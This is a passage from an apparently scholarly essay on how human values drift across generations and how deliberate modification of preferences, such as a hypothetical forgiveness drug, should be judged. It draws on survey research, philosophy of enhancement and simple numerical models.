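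Changes that come with age don't add up from one generation to the next. If every 20-year-old wants adventure and every 50-year-old wants security, a country's values could stay the same for a thousand years even though each person's values change. Preference drift requires 20-year-olds in one period to have different values from 20-year-olds in another. There is some sign of this in the Dutch data, where Millennials cared more about hedonism than any older generation did, and adults' hedonism stayed stable over the twelve years. The German studies can't separate the effects of aging from those of historical events, because nearly all their participants were born between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s and lived through the same events at similar ages.

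### Predicting one's own changes

People who consider modifying themselves have to guess what they would otherwise become. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied such guesses in *The End of History Illusion*, using more than 19,000 volunteers aged 18 to 68, most of whom came through a television programme's website. Some participants recalled what they were like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers could then compare 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, since both concerned the decade between 30 and 40.

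At every age, people predicted less change than those a decade older remembered. This was true of their personalities, their basic values and simple preferences such as their favourite food or type of music. In a further experiment with 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay an average of $80 to see, in the coming week, the band they had liked best ten years before.

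Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach et al.'s study relied on people's memories rather than on measured change, and that people may exaggerate how much they used to differ. Quoidbach et al. had partly anticipated this by using MIDUS, a long-running American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two MIDUS tests was 0.52. In the study's own sample, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seem to remember past change about accurately and to predict too little future change, though the comparison involves different people and different questionnaires.

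A subtler problem is that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Her best single guess about her future score is then her present score, and giving it doesn't mean she is under an illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap remained, but the question was so vague that it is hard to know what people had in mind when they answered.

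Later studies compared people's predictions with how they actually changed, but they measured life satisfaction rather than values. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 MIDUS participants who had predicted their life satisfaction ten years ahead. About 36 per cent expected too little change, 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent expected too much. In a reply, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) used a different measure, the size of each person's change regardless of direction, and found that people had underestimated it on average. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirmed this, with an average change of 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale against a predicted 0.82, but also found that participants in their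 thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, measured values and personality, and their results may explain how both sides could be right. They asked American students to predict their own scores and later tested them again. In one group, students whose personality scores improved over a year had predicted an average gain of about 8 points out of 100 but gained about 13. Those whose scores got worse had predicted a gain of nearly 4 points but lost about 12. The students underestimated how much they would change, especially when the change was unwelcome. Some of the losses were probably noise, because students who happened to score unusually high the first time were likely to score lower the second. The students were also young, and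 this group was followed for only a year.

Still, the studies give some reason to doubt people who assume their present values are final. If they could fix those values in place for themselves or their children, they might overvalue doing so, just as the concert-goers overpaid.

### Four decades of surveys

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has used many of the same questions in dozens of countries. One prominent trend is a rise in what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the survey's sixth round, which ended in 2014.

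Countries have grown further apart in their values, which that average does not show. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of the country averages. Between 1981 and 2022, the spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. The share of Pakistanis who valued obedience rose from 32 to 49 per cent, while Australians came to value it less.

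Countries' values can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Canada and Hong Kong had similar average incomes in 2000, and both roughly doubled them by 2020. Over that time, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. Because their incomes were similar, wealth alone cannot explain the difference.

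Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and power may have encouraged some non-Western countries to reaffirm their own traditions. They also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike, which fits the idea of several regional paths. But widening differences between countries could equally be an early stage of convergence. When nearly everyone disapproves of something, countries cannot differ much about it. Differences grow when opinion shifts in some countries first, and shrink again if the others follow. On the most divergent questions, differences had roughly levelled off by the last three survey rounds, and nobody can yet tell whether they will shrink.

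Australians' acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 on the survey's 0-to-1 scale. The survey does not make Ammann's distinction between values and beliefs, so some people may accept divorce only because they no longer think it harms children. Even so, the preferences that people act on and vote for have changed a great deal in under two generations, without drugs or implants.

### The plough and the role of women

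New technology can also shift values indirectly, by changing how people live. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had changed ideas about women in this way. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so in societies that used the plough, men did more of the fieldwork and women worked more at home. People then came to regard this division of labour as natural.

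*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested whether gender norms produced by plough farming outlasted it. The paper used records of traditional societies to estimate how much of each country's present population descends from people who used the plough. In countries with more such ancestry, fewer women had jobs or sat in parliament, and more people agreed that men should have first claim on scarce jobs. The same pattern appeared among the children of immigrants to the United States, who shared the same laws and economy but whose parents came from different places.

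Regions that adopted the plough differ from others in many ways, and neighbouring countries share so much history that they hardly count as separate cases. To try to account for this, the researchers compared land suited to crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, with land suited to those that benefit less, such as sorghum and millet. The link between the plough and women's work remained. The method fails if soil or climate influenced gender roles other than through the plough, but the results for immigrants' children make it hard to attribute the whole link to present conditions.

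Farmers who adopted the plough unintentionally changed what their distant descendants would think of working women. The change has persisted even though most of those descendants have never farmed.

### Progress, accident or decay

Many people think such changes have a direction. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies across the world have moved over the centuries towards liberal values, and away from slavery, torture and wars of conquest. He thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths, which would make ordinary change closer to learning than to drift.

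The divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found counts against this argument because it is greatest on questions of tolerance. It does not refute the argument, since support for tolerant values in Asia and Africa held steady on average rather than falling. A larger problem is that societies tend to copy rich and powerful ones. This copying could produce a worldwide trend towards the values of powerful countries whether or not those values were true.

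William MacAskill gives chance a much larger role in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that the abolition of slavery, perhaps the clearest case of moral progress, might easily not have happened. Most large societies had accepted slavery, it was still profitable when Britain turned against it, and the campaign grew out of a small movement in which Quakers were prominent. Nobody can rerun history to check how likely abolition was, but if MacAskill is right, the values people would now use to judge a change in human nature are partly due to luck.

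In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that modern cultures are getting worse at sustaining themselves. He treats cultures as subject to natural selection. For most of history there were many small cultures, and famine, disease and war tended to eliminate those with harmful norms. Over the past few centuries these cultures have merged into a few large ones, prosperity has allowed almost any norm to survive, and both norms and living conditions have changed faster. Hanson concludes that norms now change with little to correct them. His main evidence is that birth rates in most rich countries are too low to maintain the population.

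Hanson calls a norm "maladaptive" if it makes a culture less likely to last, which is different from making it morally worse. A country that lets women decide how many children to have might shrink and still be a better place than one that doesn't. Low birth rates are also doubtful evidence of changed values, because contraception, long schooling and expensive housing would reduce births even if people wanted as many children as before. Hanson also expects that small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, could eventually replace shrinking cultures. That would be a correction, though it might take centuries and few people outside those groups would welcome it.

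Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that drift in values has driven much of history. In an online exchange, he pointed out that the spread of farming brought more inequality and slavery, but that people had not taken up farming because they had come to prefer those things. The new values largely followed the new way of life. He guesses that if technology and economies had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC as it actually did.

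Vegetarianism is a possible counter-example, since for centuries it has been far more common in India than in southern China, although the climate and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel accepts that such differences can be important and long-lasting, but thinks that over thousands of years the available technology has more influence on which kinds of society survive. The plough fits his view well. He adds that random drift could matter more if selection among societies weakened. Hanson believes it already has, so the two disagree less than they first appear to.

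### An illustration of drift and restoring pull

Simple arithmetic can illustrate why it matters whether anything corrects drift. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a society's average forgivingness starts at zero, and one unit is the standard deviation among people today. In each generation it changes as follows:

new deviation = k × old deviation + step

The number k is the share of a society's deviation that carries over to the next generation. If k is 1, nothing pulls the society back. Suppose each generation adds a random step, equally likely to go up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Many of these steps cancel out, so the typical deviation after n generations is 0.1 × √n. It reaches 1.0 after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, and keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly.

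If k is 0.9, each generation loses a tenth of the deviation it inherits. The typical deviation levels off at 0.1 ÷ √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.23, and reaches most of that value within ten generations. The table also includes a case where every step is exactly 0.1 in the same direction, as in the story of the forgiveness drug.

| Steps in each generation | After 20 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
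|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no pull (k = 1) | 0.45 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Random, with pull (k = 0.9) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Same direction, no pull (k = 1) | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Same direction, with pull (k = 0.9) | 0.88 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even a weak pull on values makes an enormous difference over a long enough time. Steps in a shared direction add up to far more change than random steps of similar size, and steps that people choose are likely to share a direction. More realistic models of cultural transmission are designed to account for how real societies influence one another and sometimes change suddenly.

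### Shared biology as a restoring pull

One plausible source of the pull is genetic. Whatever a generation believes, its children are born with nearly the same genes as children a thousand years ago, and parents have to teach their values from scratch. In the twentieth century, many Israeli kibbutzim tried to loosen family ties by having children sleep in communal houses, apart from their parents. Over the following decades, parents pressed to have their children at home at night, and by the end of the century almost every kibbutz had ended the practice. Biology may not be the whole explanation, since families outside the kibbutzim had never lived that way and the kibbutzim were also changing in other ways.

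The pull must be much stronger on some preferences than on others. No culture has taught its members to stop wanting to eat, but cultures with much the same genes have both practised and abolished slavery. Hanson sees no obvious limit to the range of values that human culture can already produce. Others think that human values have changed little in 150,000 years compared with the full range of values a mind could have. Both views could be right if biology keeps people attached to food, family and status but lets their views on matters such as slavery vary. In the illustration, k might be well below 1 for love of one's children and very close to 1 for attitudes to divorce.

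Direct modification could weaken this pull. If k rose from 0.9 to 0.99, random steps of the same size would eventually produce a typical deviation of 0.71 instead of 0.23, and at k = 1 the deviation would grow without limit. Editing or selecting genes could also move the point towards which each generation returns. If the woman's descendants selected embryos for a forgiving temperament for twenty generations and then stopped, their next children would still be born forgiving. If the point of return wandered from generation to generation, even a strong pull towards it would not limit how far a society's values could drift.

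Even if genetic changes weakened biology's pull on human values, other pressures would remain. A people who forgave every attack might not last long among less forgiving neighbours, and a society could notice that its courts had stopped working. But biology also pulls people back towards revenge, cruelty and distrust of strangers, so parents who raise gentle children have to hope that those children will raise gentle children in turn. Someone who wanted a moral improvement to last might see weakening that pull as the main attraction of changing human genes.

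## By whose values should a change of values be judged?

Harming someone means, roughly, making her life go worse than it would otherwise have gone. Most harms are easy to recognise because the victim wants much the same things before and after. A man who breaks his leg wanted to walk before the accident and still wants to after it. A change of values removes this shared standard. The woman who took the forgiveness drug could agree with her distant descendants about every fact of their lives and still disagree about whether those lives had got worse.

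The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict within one life in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she could reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man and feel that the older man could not release her from it.

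The example owes some of its force to the young man's politics, so it gives only limited support to the idea that earlier values outrank later ones. Suppose he had instead pledged his fortune to a movement that wanted to drive the Jews out of Russia, and had come to regret it by forty. Few readers would want his wife to keep that promise. People who side with the young socialist may simply be judging both men by their own values.

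### Present values

One answer is that people should judge a change by the values they hold when they choose it. Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that they plausibly have no alternative. A person who tries to choose by her future values still needs a reason to care about them, and that reason has to come from something she cares about now.

People who choose by their present values can still choose to change them, since, as Blackford points out, most people's present values include some openness to new ones. A student may pick a university partly because she hopes it will change her mind. Blackford thinks this openness is often enough for everyday choices, but that it doesn't fully solve the problem for a change as dramatic and unprecedented as radical enhancement, so he sees some merit in proceeding by small steps.

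Childhood is a difficult case for this view. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies, 2016) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's imagined "Peter Pan" pill, which would stop a child's values from ever maturing. A six-year-old who loves being six might take it gladly, but nearly every adult would think that a disaster. The comparison with adults is imperfect, but studies of the "end of history illusion" give some reason to think that adults also expect their current values to last longer than they will.

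The rule also gives no single answer over many generations. "Present" refers to a later time for each generation, so the woman, her children and her grandchildren would all apply different standards, and each would approve of the next dose.

### Later values

The best argument for using later values is that the later person has to live with the result. It would seem odd to tell a happy mother that her life has gone badly because she once expected not to enjoy having children. She also knows things about being a parent that she didn't know before.

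A change in people's values can itself cause them to approve of the change, so their later approval doesn't show that it was good. Agar uses the example of the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people" who have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. The pod people are satisfied and glad to be rid of their feelings. Agar holds that it is not objectively bad to be a pod person, but that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one. Later values also can't settle a choice between two futures if the person would approve of whichever one she chose. For example, a woman might be glad of her choice whether she had children or stayed childless.

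Approval can also come from having learned to expect little. Philosophers and economists call preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they cannot get. The political theorist Jon Elster used the example of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken a year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. The widows were probably not that much healthier, and Sen argued that women in their position had learned not to treat their own suffering as worth mentioning. The survey measured how people saw their health rather than what they wanted, but it suggests that hardship can greatly lower the standard by which people judge their own lives.

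Direct modification could do the same thing faster. The government of a country with too few homes could build more, or give people a drug that made them content to live six to a room. If people's later approval were all that mattered, the drug might be the better policy because it would be cheaper.

Not all adaptation is a mistake. A man who loses the use of his legs may take up new interests and come to like his life as much as before, and outsiders who dismiss his contentment as mere adaptation probably know less about his life than he does. His approval is some evidence that his life is going well, but it is weaker evidence if he would have approved however badly things had gone.

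### A weighted combination

Perhaps neither the present self nor the later one should decide alone. Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) summarises his book on choices such as whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew, a philosopher, suggests that a person should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. Her present self decides for the group, much as the current head of a family business does. The present self must give some weight to the values of future selves because its choices affect them, and perhaps to those of past selves if they made sacrifices for it. It may be allowed to favour its own values a little.

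The woman deciding whether to take the forgiveness drug could reason in this way. In this invented example, she expects her values to stay the same if she refuses the drug, and both her present and later selves would give that life 6 points. Her present self gives life on the drug only 4, because she thinks some offences deserve a grudge. Her later self, on the drug, would give it 9. If w is the weight on her present values, then:

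value of taking the drug = 4w + 9(1 − w)

| Weight on present values | Taking the drug | Refusing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 6.0 | Refuse |
| 70% | 5.5 | 6.0 | Refuse |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.0 | Take it |
| 30% | 7.5 | 6.0 | Take it |

The answer changes at a weight of 60 per cent. Pettigrew accepts that his principles do not fix exact weights, so two reasonable people could agree on every score and still choose differently.

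A deeper problem is that the drug determines how generously the later self scores her life. If it made her so delighted with everything that she gave her new life 100 points, her present values would need about 98 per cent of the weight to justify refusing the drug. Capping the scale would prevent this, but she would then have to explain why the top score means the same thing for both selves.

Extending the method to a family makes this worse. If the woman and each of twenty later generations counted equally, she would have less than 5 per cent of the total weight. If a change produced enough contented descendants, they could outvote the people who had to decide whether to begin it. She and her descendants also aren't parts of one person, as Pettigrew's selves are, so her duties to them can't rest on that.

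### Standards that do not depend on preferences

Some philosophers think that certain things are good or bad for people whatever they want. On this view, the widows of Singur were badly off because they were ill, and their low expectations made no difference. Martha Nussbaum, for example, lists capabilities that every person should have, including health, bodily safety and the chance to form and revise their own plan of life.

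A standard of this kind is needed to make sense of what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "desired dystopia". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord considers terrible futures from which humanity could never recover and sorts them by who wants them. In some, nearly everyone dislikes their world but nobody can change it. In others, a small group forces its wishes on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, so surveying them would not reveal that it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Ord's examples include a civilisation that never recognises some serious form of injustice, and one whose members replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing.

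The independent standard is hard to identify. Blackford discusses Allen Buchanan's argument that people can judge human nature itself to be a mixture of good and bad, so they seem to have a standard somewhat independent of it. But Buchanan doesn't say where that standard comes from or whether it has any authority over people who reject it. Anyone who lists objective goods will draw on the values of her own time. A slaveholder in 1750 could sincerely have called a society of equals a desired dystopia. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would want after ideal reflection, but they then need a way to tell good reflection from bad.

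People with very different values might still agree on a short list of harms, such as pain, hunger and early death. These are bad on almost any view, because they hurt and because they get in the way of nearly everything else a person could want. In the story of the drug, the beaten child is in pain whatever his parents think about calling the police, so the list would cover that harm. It would be much less useful for judging a world in which nobody suffers and nobody cares about music, truth or other people.

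### Consent to an unknown change

Adults usually have the right to take risks with their own lives, but their consent may not be enough to justify changing their values. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, gives one reason why. Such an experience can teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, as seeing red for the first time would. It can also change her core preferences or her sense of who she is. People normally choose by imagining what each option would be like and asking how much they would value it, and a person considering a transformative experience cannot do either reliably.

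In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) argue that a choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she has enough relevant information about where it leads. Nobody can have that information before a transformative experience, and some enhancements would be transformative, so choosing those enhancements rationally may be impossible in principle. They compare the chooser to a game show contestant who wants whichever of two boxes holds more money, but knows only irrelevant details, such as that one box is fluffy and orange and the other is shiny and purple.

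Their likely candidates include joining several minds into one and expanding a person's empathy until she cares about distant strangers as much as about her family. They don't claim that most enhancements are like this. They also allow that someone could rationally choose such a change to discover what it is like.

She could ask people who have already done it, but Lyreskog and McKeown use the example of astronauts to suggest that such accounts may not prepare her. Many astronauts describe a profound change of outlook on seeing the Earth from space, and the experience still seems to transform later astronauts who can read those accounts. It also affects people differently. Buzz Aldrin wrote that after walking on the Moon he could find no project worth devoting himself to, and he struggled with alcoholism for years. Reports from people who have changed are useful evidence about how satisfied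 she is likely to be, but they don't tell her whether she should want to become like them, because these people judge their lives by their new values.

Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that a person facing such a choice can at least rationally choose to stay as she is, because she knows what that involves. This is doubtful, because a contestant who knows that one box holds £10 still cannot tell whether to prefer it to a sealed one. Lyreskog and McKeown do not think that the lack of informed consent justifies a ban, since nobody bans parenthood or space travel. They would rather have others around to help people decide.

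Their argument is weakest when the change is small. The woman already knows roughly what it is like to forgive someone, so she can give informed consent to becoming slightly more forgiving, and so can each of her descendants. But nobody asks any of them to consent to all twenty steps.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises human abilities to levels within or close to what is possible now. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond that. His objection is that people have reason to avoid a change that would make them stop caring about what they now care about, even if they would then have something better and would not miss what they had lost.

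Agar's main examples concern marriage. If a woman greatly increases her intelligence and her husband does not, their shared interests may come to bore her, and she may begin to relate to him as an adult relates to a child. If both increase their intelligence, their interests may diverge. Agar also worries that enhancement would have no natural stopping point. Children outgrow their values too, but their values become fairly stable in adulthood. A person who kept enhancing herself might never reach such a stage.

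Davies finds some of this persuasive but thinks Agar exaggerates. A much cleverer woman might tire of Bach, but she would probably still love music, and she and her husband could go on enjoying food, sex, travel and conversation. Agar gives no reason to expect that a couple who were both enhanced would grow apart. Davies also thinks people can stop improving themselves at a somewhat arbitrary point. He compares this to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further one goes, where most people would eventually stop and put down their towels.

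More basically, Davies thinks Agar's argument depends on personal values, not specifically human ones as Agar claims. A young radical might dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father and try to prevent it, although there is nothing inhuman about capitalism. Someone tormented by his emotions might lose little by becoming an emotionless pod person. Basing the argument on personal values makes it more plausible but weaker, because it no longer gives everyone the same reason to refuse modification.

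Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, accepts Agar's objections to sudden change and proposes gradual enhancement to avoid them. Each generation would make only a moderate enhancement, after debating it. After enough generations, people would have abilities that seem radical today, but no individual would have gone through a radical change.

To make this work, Brennan has to add that people should receive some of the enhancements before birth or in infancy. Otherwise each new child would start from the original human condition and need the whole accumulated change at once. Babies have no settled values to lose, so the change would not alienate them from anything, but they also can't consent to it. Brennan's method protects every individual from losing her values by introducing new values in people who haven't yet formed any.

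Brennan concedes that humanity as a whole might still lose something, since enhanced people might care about present-day humans as little as people now care about *Homo erectus*. He replies that the loss would be a side effect of progress, and that any generation could stop if evidence showed that things were getting worse. Being able to stop is a safeguard for changes in strength or memory, but people examining the evidence about changes in values would be using standards that earlier changes had given them.

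### Changing people to conserve what they value

The worry about losing existing values resembles a view that the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist, called conservatism. Cohen thought that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a better one. It would be wrong to destroy a beautiful statue just because the stone could make a slightly finer one. Most people feel this most strongly about those they love. A man who would leave his wife for anyone who offered slightly better company misunderstands marriage. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason.

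The philosopher John Danaher argues that conservatism of this kind, which seems to count against enhancement, is a reason to develop it. His premise is that machines are already changing the way people live. Suppose a surgeon has spent decades mastering her craft, and her hospital buys robots that operate more precisely. The patients may benefit, but she loses work that gave her life much of its meaning. If the hospital had instead invested in drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration, it might have achieved better results and kept her in the operating theatre. Danaher sees similar threats to democratic government, as officials rely on algorithms that citizens cannot understand, and to personal achievement, as people leave more of their daily tasks to machines.

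A conservative could reply that resisting the machines would be simpler. Danaher agrees that this might be ideal but doubts that anyone could do it in all three areas, because the technology is so useful and widespread. He also admits that automation is advancing much faster than biomedical enhancement, so his remedy might arrive too late.

His argument works best for abilities. A drug that steadies the surgeon's hands need not affect what she wants. But he also suggests that drugs could help preserve feelings such as gratitude, empathy and solidarity, which is a much larger step. Parents who feared that their children were losing interest in religion or family life could use the same reasoning to justify drugging them. Direct modification can also stop values from changing, so someone who wants to conserve present values may have a motive to use it.

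### Approving each step and approving the whole path

Gradual change seems to answer many of these objections, since everyone gets something she wants. The reasoning behind this is roughly as follows:

1. Each generation approves of the next small change.
2. If each generation approves of the next change, then nobody has grounds to object to the series as a whole.
3. Therefore, nobody has grounds to object to the series as a whole.

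The second premise is false. Approval would carry over from step to step if one judge with fixed standards made every comparison, because someone who prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. In stepwise endorsement, one judge prefers B to A and a different judge prefers C to B, so approval need not carry over.

A small invented model makes this precise. Suppose people at forgivingness level x would most like their children to be at level x + 1, and dislike other outcomes in proportion to their distance from it. They then score any level y as follows:

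score = −|y − (x + 1)|

The woman starts at level 0. She gives level 1 a score of 0, the best possible, and level 0 a score of −1, so she approves of the first step. Her children, at level 1, prefer level 2 for the same reason, and each later generation also prefers the level above its own. But the woman gives level 2 a score of −1, the same as for no change, level 3 a score of −2, and level 20 a score of −19. Every generation gets what it most wants, yet the result is far worse by her standards than if nobody had ever taken the drug. If she could foresee the whole path and had no way to stop it later, she would refuse even the first dose.

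Davies gives a more lifelike example of a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years they gradually grow apart, until their marriage is a convenient arrangement that looks good to voters. By the end they regard their early love as naive and have no regrets. Davies thinks that if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

This further weakens Suber's argument from consent at every step, but it does not show that the outcome is bad. A landowner in 1700 might have approved of slightly kinder treatment for his slaves, his grandson of somewhat more, and so on until his descendants abolished slavery. Abolition would have appalled the landowner, but he would have been wrong to object to it.

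### Does the first generation's verdict deserve any privilege?

Only the first generation can decide not to begin modification, and its members have to make that choice with the values they have. This gives them responsibility but not special insight. Their values came from parents, teachers and historical accidents, and their ancestors would have rejected many of those values. If coming earlier were enough to give a generation's judgment authority, people living now would have to defer to people in the Middle Ages.

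A better reason to listen to the first generation is that the drug did not shape its judgement, whatever other faults the woman's disapproval may have. Earlier doses did shape the opinions of the later generations who approve of the drug, so their approval is not independent evidence in its favour.

Her descendants have an advantage too, since they know what their society is like and she can only imagine it. They may have found that crime fell and families stopped passing down old quarrels. If they could explain this in terms she understood, she might change her mind without taking the drug. But she would learn very little if they could only tell her that she would agree after taking it.

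People are not always better judges of a change in their values before it happens. A severely depressed man may find every argument for staying alive unconvincing until an antidepressant starts to work, and he is not better placed to judge those arguments before he takes it. The unmodified person's judgement should therefore be considered, but it should not be enough to rule out a change. It matters most when later generations' only argument for the change is that they are satisfied with it.

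### Judging how the change came about

If people cannot agree on whose values to judge the result by, it may be better to judge the process. Ammann proposes that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it.

Three people in Ammann's examples come to love jazz. Daniel finds it dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering substances to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing many videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not, although they end up with the same taste. Finley's case is unclear because nobody forced Finley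 to watch, but the company designed the algorithm mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

The proposal explains why people object to brainwashing even when it instils harmless preferences. It also removes the need to choose between the earlier person's standards and the later person's. Ammann offers it as a starting point and says that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case.

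Upbringing is one of the hard cases, because no child directs her own. Another is a change that works only if the person gives up control for a while, as when an alcoholic asks a clinic not to let him leave for a month. He directs the process by choosing it, but he can't stop it during that month. The rule may also forbid some very good changes. Ammann accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out, but thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse.

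A legitimate change of values can still be bad. A man might deliberately train himself to enjoy cruelty, checking his progress at every stage and remaining free to stop. Ammann does not claim otherwise, since legitimacy concerns how a change happens, not whether its result is good.

The forgiving family raises a more serious problem. Nobody prevents them from giving up the drug, so they seem able to correct their course. But they would do so only if they thought something was wrong, and each dose makes them less likely to think so. Unlike Elsa, whose cult takes away her freedom to leave, the family would stay free to stop for five hundred years and never do it. To handle this case, Ammann's rule would have to protect people's ability to recognise a reason to stop, and deciding what counts as such a reason brings back the disagreement about values.

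### When refining one's values pays

Thinking about one's values can still be worthwhile. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, someone who works out what she values before acting can expect to do better than someone who acts at once. They extend an older theorem that free information about the world never lowers the expected value of a rational person's choice.

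They illustrate the idea with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first the two see only a fixed prize to divide or fight over. After some thought, the arborist realises that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that she mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

The reasoning for one person works in a similar way. Suppose the woman is considering whether to forgive her brother and values doing so at 5 points. On reflection, she sees that she could forgive him silently or after telling him how he hurt her. She does not yet know which she will prefer, but thinks it equally likely that she will value silence at 8 and speaking at 2, or the reverse. If she acted without thinking, she would be equally likely to do either, and would get 5 on average. If she thinks first, she can pick the version worth 8. In general, if u₁ and u₂ are the values she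 will give the two versions, and p is the probability of the first version if she simply goes ahead, then:

expected value of max(u₁, u₂) > expected value of [p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂]

The better of two options is always worth more than a mixture of the two, except when they are equally good.

London and Mohseni's result depends on several assumptions. The most important is a reflection principle, which requires that her present valuation of an act equal the average valuation she expects to have after thinking about it, so she can't expect reflection to push her in a particular direction. She must also be uncertain about what she will find, in a way that gives an exact tie zero probability. The basic theorem assumes that reflection uses up nothing she values. If each round uses up a fixed amount and the gains shrink towards zero, she should continue only while the expected gain from another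 round is at least that amount.

Taking the forgiveness drug violates the reflection principle because the woman knows in advance that it will make her value forgiveness more. London and Mohseni distinguish their result from transformative experiences. Their result concerns people who specify more precisely what they already care about, which by Ammann's account may be closer to unfolding a value than to changing one.

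A process can meet the formal conditions without improving anyone's values. Suppose a drug left the woman's average valuation of forgiving her brother at 5, but made her love one way of doing it and hate the other, at random. She would again choose the version she now valued at 8, and the calculation would again show a gain of 3 points. The gain is real only if her new valuations are a better guide than her old ones. That is a reasonable assumption if they came from an evening of honest thought, but much less so if they came from a drug.

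## Is there any default that leaves human preferences alone?

Culture, technology and natural selection have always altered what people want, and they would continue to do so even if everyone stopped trying to influence values. People who cannot agree on how to judge a change of values might decide not to intervene, so that nobody has to choose what later generations should want, but values would still change. Anyone who calls a policy neutral has to explain which of these influences it allows, and why.

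Seven policies have some claim to be the default.

| Policy | What it protects | What still shapes preferences | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the technologies | Brains and genes from deliberate change | Upbringing, advertising, laws, other inventions | Whoever defines the banned technologies |
| Keep people biologically unmodified | The inherited pull on preferences | Culture, and who has children | Whoever defines "unmodified" |
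| Preserve the values of a chosen date | What people valued then | The schools, laws or drugs that hold values in place | The generation that picks the date |
| Average values over time | Continuity with the past | The same pressures as before, more slowly | Whoever sets the period |
| Follow what people would have wanted without the technology | Judgement that the technology did not shape | Everything else in the imagined world | Whoever describes that world |
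| Leave each choice to individuals | Adults' freedom to run their own lives | Prices, peers, sellers and parents | Individuals, from options that others provide |
| Let competition decide | No particular preference, but it avoids central control | Selection for whatever spreads | Nobody, though the winners' values prevail |

### Banning the technologies

A ban is the most obvious way to leave people's preferences alone, but its supporters would have to decide what it covers. Dopamine agonists, semaglutide and paroxetine can all alter appetites or personality, and doctors prescribe them for other reasons. Banning everything that changes preferences would take medicine away from people who need it to walk. If the ban covered only treatments meant to change preferences, these drugs would stay on sale, and their side effects could still gradually change the preferences of a whole society.

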